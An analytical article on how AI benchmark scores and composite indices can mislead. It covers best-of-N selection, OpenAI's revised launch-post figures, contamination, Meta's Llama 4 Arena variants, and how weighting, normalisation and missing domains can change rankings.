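*Accelerate Bench* (2026) tests how well coding agents speed up existing programs. Its scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points across three rounds. GLM-5.3-Flash averaged 25.6%, slightly below xAI's Grok 4.6 at 26.2%. Reporting only GLM-5.3-Flash's best round, 29.1%, would have put it almost three points above Grok 4.6's average.

On other tests, a developer would gain little by reporting its luckiest run. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted each of 50 computer tasks five times at low reasoning effort. It fully solved 42 tasks every time, two tasks in four of the five runs, and six tasks never. Its average score was 87.2%, and a run that solved all 44 tasks it ever solved would have scored only 88.0%.

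In a composite index, the size of the bias depends on what the developer picks. Take an index with nine equally weighted components, each with a standard deviation of 2 points, and suppose that luck on one test is independent of luck on the others. An honest single run of the whole index has a standard deviation of only

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{9}} \approx 0.67 \text{ points},$$

because good luck on some tests offsets bad luck on others. Now suppose the developer runs everything five times and takes the best result on each component. Every component is then 2.3 points too high on average, and so is the total. Nothing cancels, because the developer has thrown the bad luck away. The bias is 2.33 / 0.67, or about 3.5 times the standard error of an honest score.

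If the developer instead picks the best of five complete runs, it has to accept that run's bad results along with the good ones, so the bias is only 1.16 × 0.67, or about 0.8 points.

| Runs | Average excess, best run on each component | Average excess, best complete run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 1.0 |

If two systems are equally good, but one developer reports a single run and the other reports the best of five complete runs, the second developer's system will rank first five times out of six. If the second developer instead combines the best score on each component from the five runs, its system will rank first more than 99% of the time.

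Real indices won't match the example exactly, because some components are much noisier than others and a shared cause, such as an overloaded server, can lower several scores at once. Shared causes would make the honest score noisier but wouldn't change the 2.3-point bias from picking each component's best run. *AgentLens* (2026) combines several measures of a coding agent's work into a quality index, which had a standard deviation of 0.94 points over five runs of one model, roughly the amount of noise expected. The best of five complete runs would therefore be about 1.1 points too high.

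Choosing among settings is different from choosing among repeated runs of the same setting, because one setting may really be better. A developer can separate real improvement from luck by running the winning setting again and publishing the new result, since only the real improvement carries over to the new run.

### The changing scores in OpenAI's launch post

The Astra launch post is a rare case where outsiders could see published scores change. OpenAI posted it shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September 2026, withdrew it for reasons it wouldn't disclose, and republished it later that afternoon. Forlini compared archived copies and found changes in five metrics. The table combines her figures with those in the post as it stood on 5 September.

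| Result | 3 September, 2:23 p.m. | 3 September, by 5:20 p.m. | 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
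| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

Some of the edits went against OpenAI's interest. A higher ExploitBench score for Sol made Astra's progress look smaller, and the HealthBench changes helped Anthropic. TNW judged that the changes mostly favoured OpenAI. That fits the first evening, when the post had a halved hallucination rate for Astra and a mathematics score almost ten points lower for Fable 5.1. It doesn't fit the outcome two days later, when Astra was up 0.2 points on one test from the first version and two of Anthropic's models were up 1.5 and 1.9 points on another. However, most readers probably saw the post on the first evening.

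A sixth number, Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, had changed before publication, from 98.6% in the draft for journalists to 99.9% in the live post (99.99% in Forlini's account). The 98.6% and 99.9% figures match ARC Prize's provider-adapter results at maximum and high reasoning effort, respectively, so OpenAI probably replaced the result for the top setting with the best result at any setting. OpenAI told Fortune that adjustments between a draft and a final version are normal. It also pointed to ARC Prize's independent 99.9% result and said that the harness and reasoning level, among other factors, affect scores.

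OpenAI's general explanation was that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the harness and the run. It said its edits were fixes to give the best estimate of the performance available to users. The noise is real, but it also makes it possible to select the more favorable results.

Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were harsher in the same article. They said that companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions, and that this practice, known as benchmaxxing, is "better for their marketing". They also complained that Astra's system card has "barely any details" about the internal hallucination test, not even the number of questions. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether 2% or 4.2% is the better estimate.

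Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the edits. He said the model version, time limits, harness and grading are typically still changing in the last days before a launch. He would like companies to state what changed in a test whenever they revise a score. This seems the most useful response, because honest corrections and selective reruns can produce the same edits, and readers could tell them apart only if the company explained its reasons. OpenAI later added such a note for Sol's 5.5% on ExploitBench, attributing the low score to a limit of 300 turns and giving 11.5% as the result with fewer limits.

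### Training for the test

A developer can also raise a score through the data it trains a model on. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the training data. It can happen by accident, because developers gather text from the internet and many benchmarks are public. The model may then recall an answer instead of working it out, and its score will overstate how well it handles new problems.

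OpenAI's own results show how hard contamination is to measure. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and Astra scored 100%. Because the model might have seen older flaws in training, OpenAI built a second version from flaws of the previous three months, and Astra scored 39.0% on it. The 61-point difference can't all be attributed to contamination, because the new test has only 20 flaws, OpenAI warns that some of them may not allow the required attack, and the new flaws may be harder. But the 100% score, which OpenAI put in its opening paragraph, is poor evidence of what Astra would do with a flaw it had never seen.

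A developer can also train a model for a test without using any of the test's questions, by producing thousands of exercises in the same format and style. Baack and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being informative once people optimise for it.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tested the effect with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. They trained versions of one model with the same total amount of training but different shares of Arena data. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions in the same style, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little, which suggests the model had learned the test more than any general skill.

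Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, objects that ArenaHard uses a language model as judge instead of human votes, so the result doesn't prove that a model would climb as far on Chatbot Arena. That objection is fair, but the experiment is still convincing evidence that training can target a fixed public test.

Developers can plan such targeting more easily when a composite index's components and weights are public. In the nine-part example, suppose five of the tests are public and targeted training adds five points to each. The index rises by 25 / 9, or about 2.8 points, with no change on the other four. This is one reason Artificial Analysis has added private test sets to its index. Practice on similar tasks can be legitimate, since it may teach a skill that carries over to real work. If it does, scores should also rise on tests the developer didn't train for.

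### Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena

The release of Meta's Llama 4 models in April 2025 led to a dispute about which version of a model had been scored. Meta had entered an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena. The website's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this model was customised "to optimize for human preference", in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. They released more than 2,000 of the customised model's head-to-head results and added the downloadable version to the site.

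Meta denied reports that it had artificially boosted its scores by using an internal version. Forlini writes that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted the company had "fudged" the results. The votes for the experimental version may well have been genuine, but readers could mistake them for votes on the model Meta released to the public.

Singh and colleagues then collected matches from Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025. Meta had announced only one version, but they identified 27 private Meta variants in the run-up to Llama 4, compared with ten from Google and none from academic labs. A developer could test variants anonymously, see their ratings and publish only the one it liked, which is best-of-N with models in place of runs. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also competes on Chatbot Arena, and they disclose this.

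To test whether luck alone could raise a rating, they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't resolve the problem, because a developer exploits that noise when it picks the higher rating. The intervals extend roughly 21 points to either side, which implies a standard error of about 11. The highest rating among 27 identical copies would be, on average, about two standard errors above the true rating, or just over 20 points.

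Two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 3% of the time, so part of the difference was probably real.

The two sides disagree most about how long the bias lasts. Arena estimates it at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks to zero as new votes come in. Arena also points out that the larger gains in the paper's simulation depend on how much the variants are assumed to differ. Both arguments are sound for gains that come from luck. New votes, like a rerun of the winner, remove the luck and keep any real advantage.

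But developers use the early rating in the launch announcement. A variant tuned to please voters will also keep its advantage on Chatbot Arena, even if it is no better at anything else. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first reply did not address the incentive to enter dozens of variants and keep the best. He added that hiding the other scores deprives the public of useful information about how well a developer is doing.

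Arena has since tightened its rules. Under its policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated on 30 April, if a developer tested a model anonymously before release, the model's rating stays marked as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that wants a rating shown before the model is available elsewhere must confirm in writing that the tested version is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, as they did with Llama 4, Arena removes the model until it can test it again.

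Singh and colleagues had also asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a limit on private variants, such as three at a time, but the policy includes neither. Developers may still test several variants if Arena has capacity. Arena shares the results of unreleased models only with the developer, so the public can't see how many attempts came before a published rating.

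## How much do weights and scales decide who comes first?

A developer still has to combine its test results into one score, and the weights alone can decide which system comes first. Artificial Analysis publishes its recent weights, so two real sets can easily be tried on invented scores. Version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index, from January 2026, gave a quarter of the total to each of four categories: agents (long jobs that require tools), coding, scientific reasoning and general ability. Version 4.1, in June, gave agents a larger share.

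| | System A | System B | Weight in 4.0 | Weight in 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 80 | 60 | 25% | 34% |
| Coding | 50 | 60 | 25% | 24% |
| Science | 60 | 55 | 25% | 24% |
| General | 40 | 60 | 25% | 18% |
| Index with 4.0 weights | 57.5 | 58.75 | | |
| Index with 4.1 weights | 60.8 | 58.8 | | |

B wins with the January weights and A wins with the June weights, though neither system has changed. The gap between them depends only on the components where they differ:

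$$I_A - I_B = \sum_i w_i\,(x_{A,i} - x_{B,i}) = 20\,w_{\text{agents}} - 10\,w_{\text{coding}} + 5\,w_{\text{science}} - 20\,w_{\text{general}}.$$

Each percentage point of weight moved from general ability to agents cuts B's lead over A by 0.4 points. B leads by 1.25 points under version 4.0, so a shift of just over three percentage points would put A first. An index that gave 29% to agents and 21% to general ability would therefore rank A first, and few readers would object to those weights.

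The right weights depend on what someone wants to do with the two systems, so facts about the systems alone can't settle them. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* weights many of the same tests differently for different professions, according to how often each kind of work comes up. AutomationBench-AA, which tests work across business apps, makes up 35% of the strategy and operations index, 5% of the legal index and none of the engineering index.

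### Strengths that hide weaknesses

In a weighted average, a high score on one component makes up for a low score on another, which statisticians call compensation. With equal weights, A's 20-point lead on agents cancels its 20-point deficit on general ability. With the version 4.1 weights, each point on agents makes up for 34/18, or about 1.9, points on general ability. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to indices that rank countries, notes that people choose weights to express how important each component is, but in an average the weights determine how many points on one component make up for a point lost on another.

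When GPT-6 Astra launched, its hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' knowledge test was 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TNW. Avoiding hallucinations counted for 4% of the index at the time, so the improvement alone added about 1.6 points. But Astra did worse on other tests, including banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents, so both models scored 61 and the totals showed none of these changes.

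A geometric mean makes it harder to compensate for a weakness. It multiplies the scores instead of adding them, with the weights as exponents:

$$G = \prod_i x_i^{\,w_i}.$$

With equal weights, B's lead over A grows from 1.25 points to 3 (58.7 to 55.7). With the version 4.1 weights, A's two-point lead almost disappears (58.9 to 58.8). In 2010, the United Nations switched its Human Development Index, which ranks countries on health, education and income, to a geometric mean so that a strength in one area could not fully offset a weakness in another.

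The geometric mean is a poor fit for very hard AI tests, though. A model that scores 70 on three tests and 0.4 (GPT-5.5's official score on ARC-AGI-3) on the fourth has an ordinary average of 52.6 but a geometric mean of 19.2. If it scored 0.8 on the fourth test instead, the geometric mean would rise to 22.9, while the average would rise by only 0.1. A score of zero on any test would make the whole index zero.

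When a gain on one goal shouldn't make up for a loss on another, the OECD suggests methods based only on which system is ahead on each component. One such method adds up the weights of the components each system wins. A wins agents and science, so the two systems tie at 50% each with equal weights, and A wins by 58% to 42% with the version 4.1 weights. The drawback is that A's 5-point lead on science counts as much as a 20-point lead would.

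Artificial Analysis lets a high score on one test offset a low score on another, but it doesn't always allow the same trade-off within a task. In AutomationBench-AA, a model that breaks a rule gets zero for the task, however much of the job it completed. A FrontierCode change that fails any essential check also scores zero. This strictness is sensible, since such failures can make the rest of the work useless.

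### Nominal and effective weight

The percentages that an index publishes are its nominal weights. They can differ greatly from the effective weights, which measure how much each component influences the final scores. A component on which every system scores about the same can't do much to separate them. Here are four invented systems in an index that gives 50% to an exam and 50% to a test of agent tasks:

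| System | Exam | Agent tasks | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 92 | 70 | 81 |
| K | 94 | 50 | 72 |
| L | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| M | 92 | 30 | 61 |

The agent test determines the whole ranking, apart from the tie between K and L, which the exam breaks. A standard formula from psychological testing puts a number on this:

$$\text{effective weight of component } i = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(I,\; w_i x_i)}{\operatorname{var}(I)}.$$

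The numerator measures how much the component's contribution rises and falls with the index, and the denominator measures how much the index itself varies. Here the agent test has an effective weight of 99% and the exam has 1%. A test that the best models have nearly mastered therefore keeps its nominal weight but loses most of its influence on their ranking. It still raises all their totals by a large, nearly equal amount.

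Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, give the example of a university dean who weights publications, teaching and administrative work equally. If the three scores are uncorrelated but publications have seven times the variance of the others, publications matter 49 times as much as teaching. Rescaling all three to the same variance doesn't solve the problem if they are correlated. With a correlation of 0.7 between teaching and administration, each of those two matters almost three times as much as publications, because they push the total in the same direction.

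Their measure is slightly different from the formula above, which can produce negative weights and works best when the relationships are straight lines. They ask how much less the index would vary, on average, if one component were the same for everybody. They applied this to six published indices:

- In a 2008 university ranking by the Times Higher Education Supplement, the ratio of teachers to students had a nominal weight of 20% but only about 9% of the total influence.
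- In the 2009 Human Development Index, the nominal weights ran from 11% to 33%, but all four components had nearly the same influence. The components were so closely correlated that the weights were "little more than cosmetic".
- In the Sustainable Society Index, two components had equal nominal weights. Holding the first constant would have removed about two thirds of the variation in the index, and holding the second constant would have removed less than a tenth.

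Better weights often can't fix this. Paruolo and colleagues looked for weights that would give each component its stated importance, and found that four of five indices would have needed negative weights, which penalise countries or universities for doing well on a component.

AI benchmarks are also correlated, since a newer and larger model usually does better on most of them. So across hundreds of models of all sizes, moderate changes in the weights probably make little difference to the overall order. But weights matter most in the top few places, which developers mostly care about, because the totals there are close and each model has its own strengths.

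Correlation can also lead to double counting. If an index includes two tests of the same skill, that skill gets both their weights. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, measured the effect using developers' published scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. They added copies of some benchmarks as if they were new ones. The copies had the same scores as the originals, so they added no information about the models, but with equal weights they moved each model by an average of 1.95 places.

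Lin and Lin then used a language model to compare the benchmarks' descriptions, and gave less weight to those that resembled many others. This cut the average movement to 0.63 places but didn't make the index better at predicting results on tests they had held back. The benefit could also reverse when developers reported different subsets of the tests, until Lin and Lin calculated the weights separately for each model. A shift of two places among 354 is small, but it could move a developer from first to third.

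Designers can't remove double counting with statistics alone. In an OECD example, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website had a correlation of 0.88, but the two could still be worth counting separately. Equal weighting also requires judgement, because the weights depend on how the designer groups the tests. If the current Intelligence Index gave equal weight to each of its nine tests instead of each of its four categories, knowledge work would rise from 25% to 33%, because that category has three tests and the others have two.

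### Scales are weights too

Normalisation can change a component's influence just as much as its nominal weight can. AA-Briefcase, the test of business projects, counts for 15% of the Intelligence Index, which uses its Elo rating minus 500, divided by 2,000. A 200-point lead, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about three comparisons out of four, therefore adds

$$15 \times \frac{200}{2000} = 1.5 \text{ index points}.$$

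If the company divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would add 3 points. The published weight would still be 15%, but the test would count twice as much.

The choice of 2,000 also sets how much one kind of work counts relative to another. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 command-line jobs and makes up 10% of the index, so a model would have to complete about ten more of them to gain 1.5 points. Dividing by 1,000 instead would make the same Elo lead worth about twenty jobs. Someone has to decide how many command-line jobs equal a better business report, because there is no natural answer.

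The 500 matters much less. Subtracting a different number would raise or lower every model's total equally and leave the ranking unchanged, unless a rating fell outside the limits of the scale. It could also change the ranking if the index used a geometric mean. How the ratings are calculated does matter. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis changed the statistical model behind its AA-Briefcase ratings, which shifted the ratings but mostly preserved their order. If such a change spreads the ratings further apart, the test gains effective weight even though the published formula stays the same.

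Another common method is to divide each score by the best score on that test, as the Shanghai ranking of universities does. This makes the result depend on who else is in the comparison. In the invented example below, both tests have equal weight:

| System | Test 1 | Test 2 | Plain average | Scaled, P and Q only | Scaled, with R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 20 | 50.0 | 83.3 | 66.7 |
| Q | 60 | 30 | 45.0 | 87.5 | 62.5 |
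| R | 50 | 60 | 55.0 | | 81.3 |

System P beats system Q on the plain average. If the designer divides each score by the best score on that test, Q beats P, because Q's 10-point lead on the harder test becomes a 33-point lead. If the designer then adds system R, which scores much higher on the harder test, P moves ahead of Q again. A developer could therefore change the order of two systems by adding or dropping a third.

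Rescaling every test to the same average and spread has the same drawback, since a test's original average and spread depend on which systems are in the group. Paruolo and colleagues point out that this also makes scores harder to compare between editions. Fixed limits, such as 0% and 100%, avoid that problem but leave the spreads unequal.

### Eight versions in six months

Artificial Analysis revises its index often. Its version history from June to November 2026 lists these changes:

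| Version | Began | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | June | Agents rise to 34% and general ability falls to 18%; new versions of several tests; IFBench, a test of following instructions, leaves |
| 4.1.1 | August | New AI graders for three tests; updated banking test |
| 4.2 | September | AA-Briefcase enters at 15% and GDP.pdf, a test on long professional documents, at 10%; GPQA Diamond leaves |
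| 4.3 | September | AutomationBench-AA replaces the banking test; Terminal-Bench 4.0 replaces 2.1 |
| 4.3.1 | September | New AI judges for two tests |
| 4.3.2 | September | New method for calculating Elo ratings |
| 5.0 | October | Three new tests enter and four leave; each category returns to 25% |
| 5.0.1 | November | Improved grading of CritPt, a physics test |

Five of the nine tests in the August index are gone, and similarly named successors have replaced the other four. The return to 25% per category didn't restore the January index, because Artificial Analysis had replaced most of the tests and renamed the agents category "Knowledge Work".

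Artificial Analysis has good reasons for these revisions, mainly saturated tests and the need for private ones. It also rescores models under new versions, so readers can still compare them within a single version, but scores from different versions aren't comparable. GPT-6 Astra's score, like Claude Fable 5's, fell after launch, from 61 to 57 at maximum effort, with no suggestion that the model had become worse.

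The timing of a revision can also help or hurt a particular model. Version 4.2 came out the day after Astra's launch. TNW reports that Astra had gained about 80 Elo points on long knowledge-work projects, almost certainly on AA-Briefcase. The launch-day index didn't yet include that test, so the gain didn't affect Astra's score, but it would add 0.6 points under the current formula. There is no sign that Artificial Analysis timed the change for or against OpenAI. A developer running its own index could make the same kind of change after seeing its own results, and justify it equally well.

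### Epoch AI's method

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind give the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which has no weights set by hand. The formula predicts the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ from three numbers:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

$C_m$ is the model's ability and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. If they are equal, the predicted score is 50%. The slope, $\alpha_b$, sets how quickly scores rise as ability increases. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because a small gain in ability tends to take a model from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them.

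On the paper's original scale, GPT-5 has an ability of 2.65 and the older GPT-4o has 1.77. On an imaginary benchmark with a slope of 4 and a difficulty of 1, the formula predicts scores of 99.9% for GPT-5 and 95.6% for GPT-4o. On a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 2.5, it predicts 65% and 5%. The difference in ability is the same, but the second gap would count 14 times as much as the first in an average of raw scores.

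A computer estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, starting with a guess and adjusting them all until the predictions match the known scores as closely as possible. The paper used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a result. The method can still compare two models that share no benchmark if each shares some with a third model.

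This also solves part of the scaling problem. The curve is almost flat near 0% and 100%, so a score there gives little information about a model's exact ability and has little influence on the estimate. At 98%, a small increase in ability raises the score only about a thirteenth as much as it would at 50%. Saturated tests therefore lose influence without anyone having to remove them. The formula needs scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI leaves out tests that use ratings like AA-Briefcase's.

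The choice of benchmarks still works as a hidden set of weights. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that if Epoch AI split one benchmark into two similar halves and entered both, its influence would roughly double. The researchers also think their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. If systems A and B took four tests with identical difficulties and slopes, the method would rank them as a plain average does, with B ahead. The method adjusts for each test's difficulty and slope, but it can't determine how much coding should matter compared with general knowledge.

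The formula also assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't true and say they chose it for simplicity. The formula still works fairly well, and its predictions account for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But some of the errors form a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the coding test, and several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A separate Epoch AI analysis by Greg Burnham found a second dimension in the data, strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, which he called "Claudiness".

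The ECI treats such differences as errors in its predictions. Epoch AI warns that a very specialised model may get a low score even if it is excellent in its own field, so it also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics tests as would be expected of a model with a general ECI of 160.

A high ECI also doesn't mean a model can do a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

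### Where GPT-6 Astra ranked

The two indices disagreed about Astra. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Epoch AI's figures. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the launch-day results on the Intelligence Index and on a separate index for coding agents.

| Model | ECI | ECI, software engineering | Intelligence Index | Coding Agent Index |
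|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 | 61 | 67 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 | 66 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | | 61 | 65 |

Epoch AI ranked Astra first, while Artificial Analysis' launch-time page, *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, ranked it eighth of 202 models. Only one of the two independent indices therefore supported OpenAI's claim to have the world's most intelligent model.

The specialised indices agree much better. Both organisations put Fable 5.1 three points ahead of Astra on software, although their scales differ. The overall indices probably disagree mainly because of what else they count. Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index, and the ECI includes several mathematics tests. The Intelligence Index had no dedicated mathematics test by then, because Artificial Analysis had removed the last one in January. It also gave agent tasks 34% of the weight, and Astra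 had slipped on at least one of them. The specialised results could be a good guide for choosing a model for mathematics or software, but neither total could.

Astra's lead of about two points on the ECI is also small. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for o3 extends about 1.6 points in each direction. If Astra and Fable 5.1 have similar intervals and independent errors, they would score at least two points apart about one time in seven even if they were equally able. Even if the lead is real, it amounts to about seven weeks of progress, since the best ECI score has been rising by 14 points a year.

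### Choosing weights after the results

A developer that designs its own index can see its results before setting the weights, and can then nearly always find weights that put its system first. The simplest way is to find a component on which the system beats every rival and increase that component's weight until the system leads overall. A system that leads on no component may still come first. Suppose one rival scores 90 and 20 on two tests, another scores 20 and 90, and the developer's system scores 60 on both. With equal weights, the developer's system averages 60 and each rival averages 55.

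The search fails only if some weighted average of the rivals' scores equals or beats the developer's system on every component. This is rarely the case among systems of similar quality. If five systems are equally good and luck alone decides who wins each of nine components, any given system has an 87% chance of winning at least one:

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{4}{5}\right)^9 \approx 0.87.$$

Real results are correlated, so a developer is less likely to find weights that put it first if one rival is strong on every component. Extreme weights would also look suspicious. But a developer that also chooses the components and scales can try many more combinations, and in a close contest it may need to move only a few percentage points of weight, as with A and B.

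The OECD describes a method called "benefit of the doubt", which openly gives each country the weights that suit it best. The method is defensible because it favours every country in the same way. A developer that chooses weights that suit its own system and applies them to its rivals favours only itself. This may not be deliberate, since the abilities it worked hardest on are likely to be the ones it considers most important.

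The most useful remedy is to publish every component score alongside the total, so that readers can apply their own weights. The OECD also recommends recalculating an index under different choices of components, scales, weights and averaging methods, and reporting each rank with its range. As an example, add a system C to the first comparison, with scores of 75, 65, 65 and 65, and let each category's weight vary between 15% and 35%:

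| System | Lowest index | Highest index | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 66.5 | 68.5 | 1 |
| A | 52.5 | 62.5 | 2–3 |
| B | 58.25 | 59.25 | 2–3 |

C comes first with any weights between 15% and 35%, so the claim that it is the best of the three doesn't depend on which of those weights the designer picks, but the order of A and B does. A's index also varies by ten points and B's by only one, so a buyer can see that A is the specialist. The limits on the weights are themselves a choice, so a developer should announce them, along with the components and the scales, before it runs the tests.

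## What happens when part of an index does not apply to a system?

Some systems can't take every test in an index. A text-only model, for example, can't transcribe a recording. Before scaling, weighting and combining the components, whoever calculates the index has to count the missing score as zero, estimate it or leave the component out. This decision matters a lot for the ten-domain AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues, which covers abilities, such as hearing and drawing, that many AI systems don't have.

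### How the AGI score works

The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, psychologists' classification of human mental abilities based on about a century of test results. Each domain is worth 10 points out of 100.

| Domain | Examples of the tasks | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Get top marks in US Advanced Placement (AP) school exams; recognise a famous song | 8 | 9 |
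| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document; write an essay | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Complete pattern puzzles; plan a trip with fixed dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reorder a list; answer questions about a film | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story after 48 hours' worth of other experiences | 0 | 0 |
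| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in a minute; state facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise objects; generate pictures; rotate shapes mentally | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe noisy speech; keep a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React, read and calculate as fast as an average well-educated adult | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The framework has no fixed list of questions, so a system's score depends heavily on the assessor. By a rough count of the paper's appendices, about half of the 100 points have a named test with a pass mark, such as more than 85% on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. For most of the others, including all ten points for long-term memory storage, the assessor has to choose or write the test items and judge the answers.

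The pass marks also leave room for judgement. Some are necessary but not sufficient, and others are sufficient only if the system also passes checks for memorised answers. Four points depend on two sets of pattern puzzles that the researchers keep private, so outsiders can't repeat that part of the scoring exactly. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people may publish different estimates, and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable.

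This flexibility suits a definition that has to outlast today's benchmarks, but it makes the scores less precise than they look. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) quotes 58% for GPT-5, so the official figure of 57% has probably changed by a point since the first version. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. A developer that publishes an AGI score for a newer system is therefore probably relying on its own assessment, and if it compares that score with 57%, it is comparing its system with a model from 2025.

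### Criticism of the test items

Some of the sample items are weak. One test of visual working memory involves showing the system a film and asking about it, for instance whether a dwarf in *Avengers: Infinity War* is taller than Thor, but a chatbot can sometimes answer such questions without seeing the film. A commenter on the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues on the forum GreaterWrong put four of them to DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, without showing it the films or letting it search the web. It answered the first correctly in two of three attempts and failed the second every time. It got the third right only after the commenter clarified which *Star Wars* film it was about. On the fourth, it named the right character but the wrong animal.

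A system could therefore earn credit for watching a film it hadn't seen. The scoring rules partly prevent this by giving no point to a system that can't process the film, whatever it answers. Hendrycks and colleagues also write that solving their examples doesn't prove a system can do the task. But if a system accepts video, an assessor who uses a famous film can't tell whether the system watched it or remembered a plot summary, so an unreleased film would be a much better test.

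The same reader objected that many of the knowledge questions come from old AP exams, which probably appear in the training data several times. The paper already advises assessors to rephrase questions or use similar new ones, and an exam result counts only if the system passes checks for memorisation. However, the paper sets no limit on how far a score may fall after rephrasing, so the assessor has to decide that as well.

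*a bad definition of agi*, a LessWrong forum essay, criticizes the rules about which parts of a system to switch off. The memory tests ban external tools such as web search because Hendrycks and colleagues regard search as a workaround that hides a poor memory. The essay questions why written step-by-step reasoning isn't considered a workaround too. GPT-5 took the tests in its "Auto" mode, which allows such reasoning. The rules also vary by item, since questions on current affairs permit search.

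Some restriction on tools is necessary, because letting a model look up every answer tests its search ability rather than its memory. But the essay is right that the paper has no general rule for telling a workaround from a real ability. GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage (10 points) and on avoiding hallucinations (4 points). If assessors allowed tools, its total could rise from 57 to at most 71, which would require passing everything in both areas. Assessors therefore have to decide what counts as the system before they decide which tests apply to it.

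### Three totals from the same results

Suppose a new system averages 70% on seven domains, and nobody can test it on vision, hearing and one other domain.

| Treatment of the three gaps | Calculation | Total | Compared with GPT-5's 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count each as 0 | (7 × 70 + 3 × 0) / 10 | 49 | 8 below |
| Assume 30 for each | (7 × 70 + 3 × 30) / 10 | 58 | 1 above |
| Leave them out | (7 × 70) / 7 | 70 | 13 above |

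The system loses to GPT-5, roughly ties with it or beats it easily, on exactly the same evidence. If $a$ is the score the assessor assumes for each missing domain, then

$$\text{total} = \frac{7 \times 70 + 3a}{10} = 49 + 0.3a.$$

The total reaches 57 when $a$ is about 27. Leaving the domains out produces the same total as setting $a$ to 70, so even this option amounts to assuming that the system is as good at seeing and hearing as it is at everything else.

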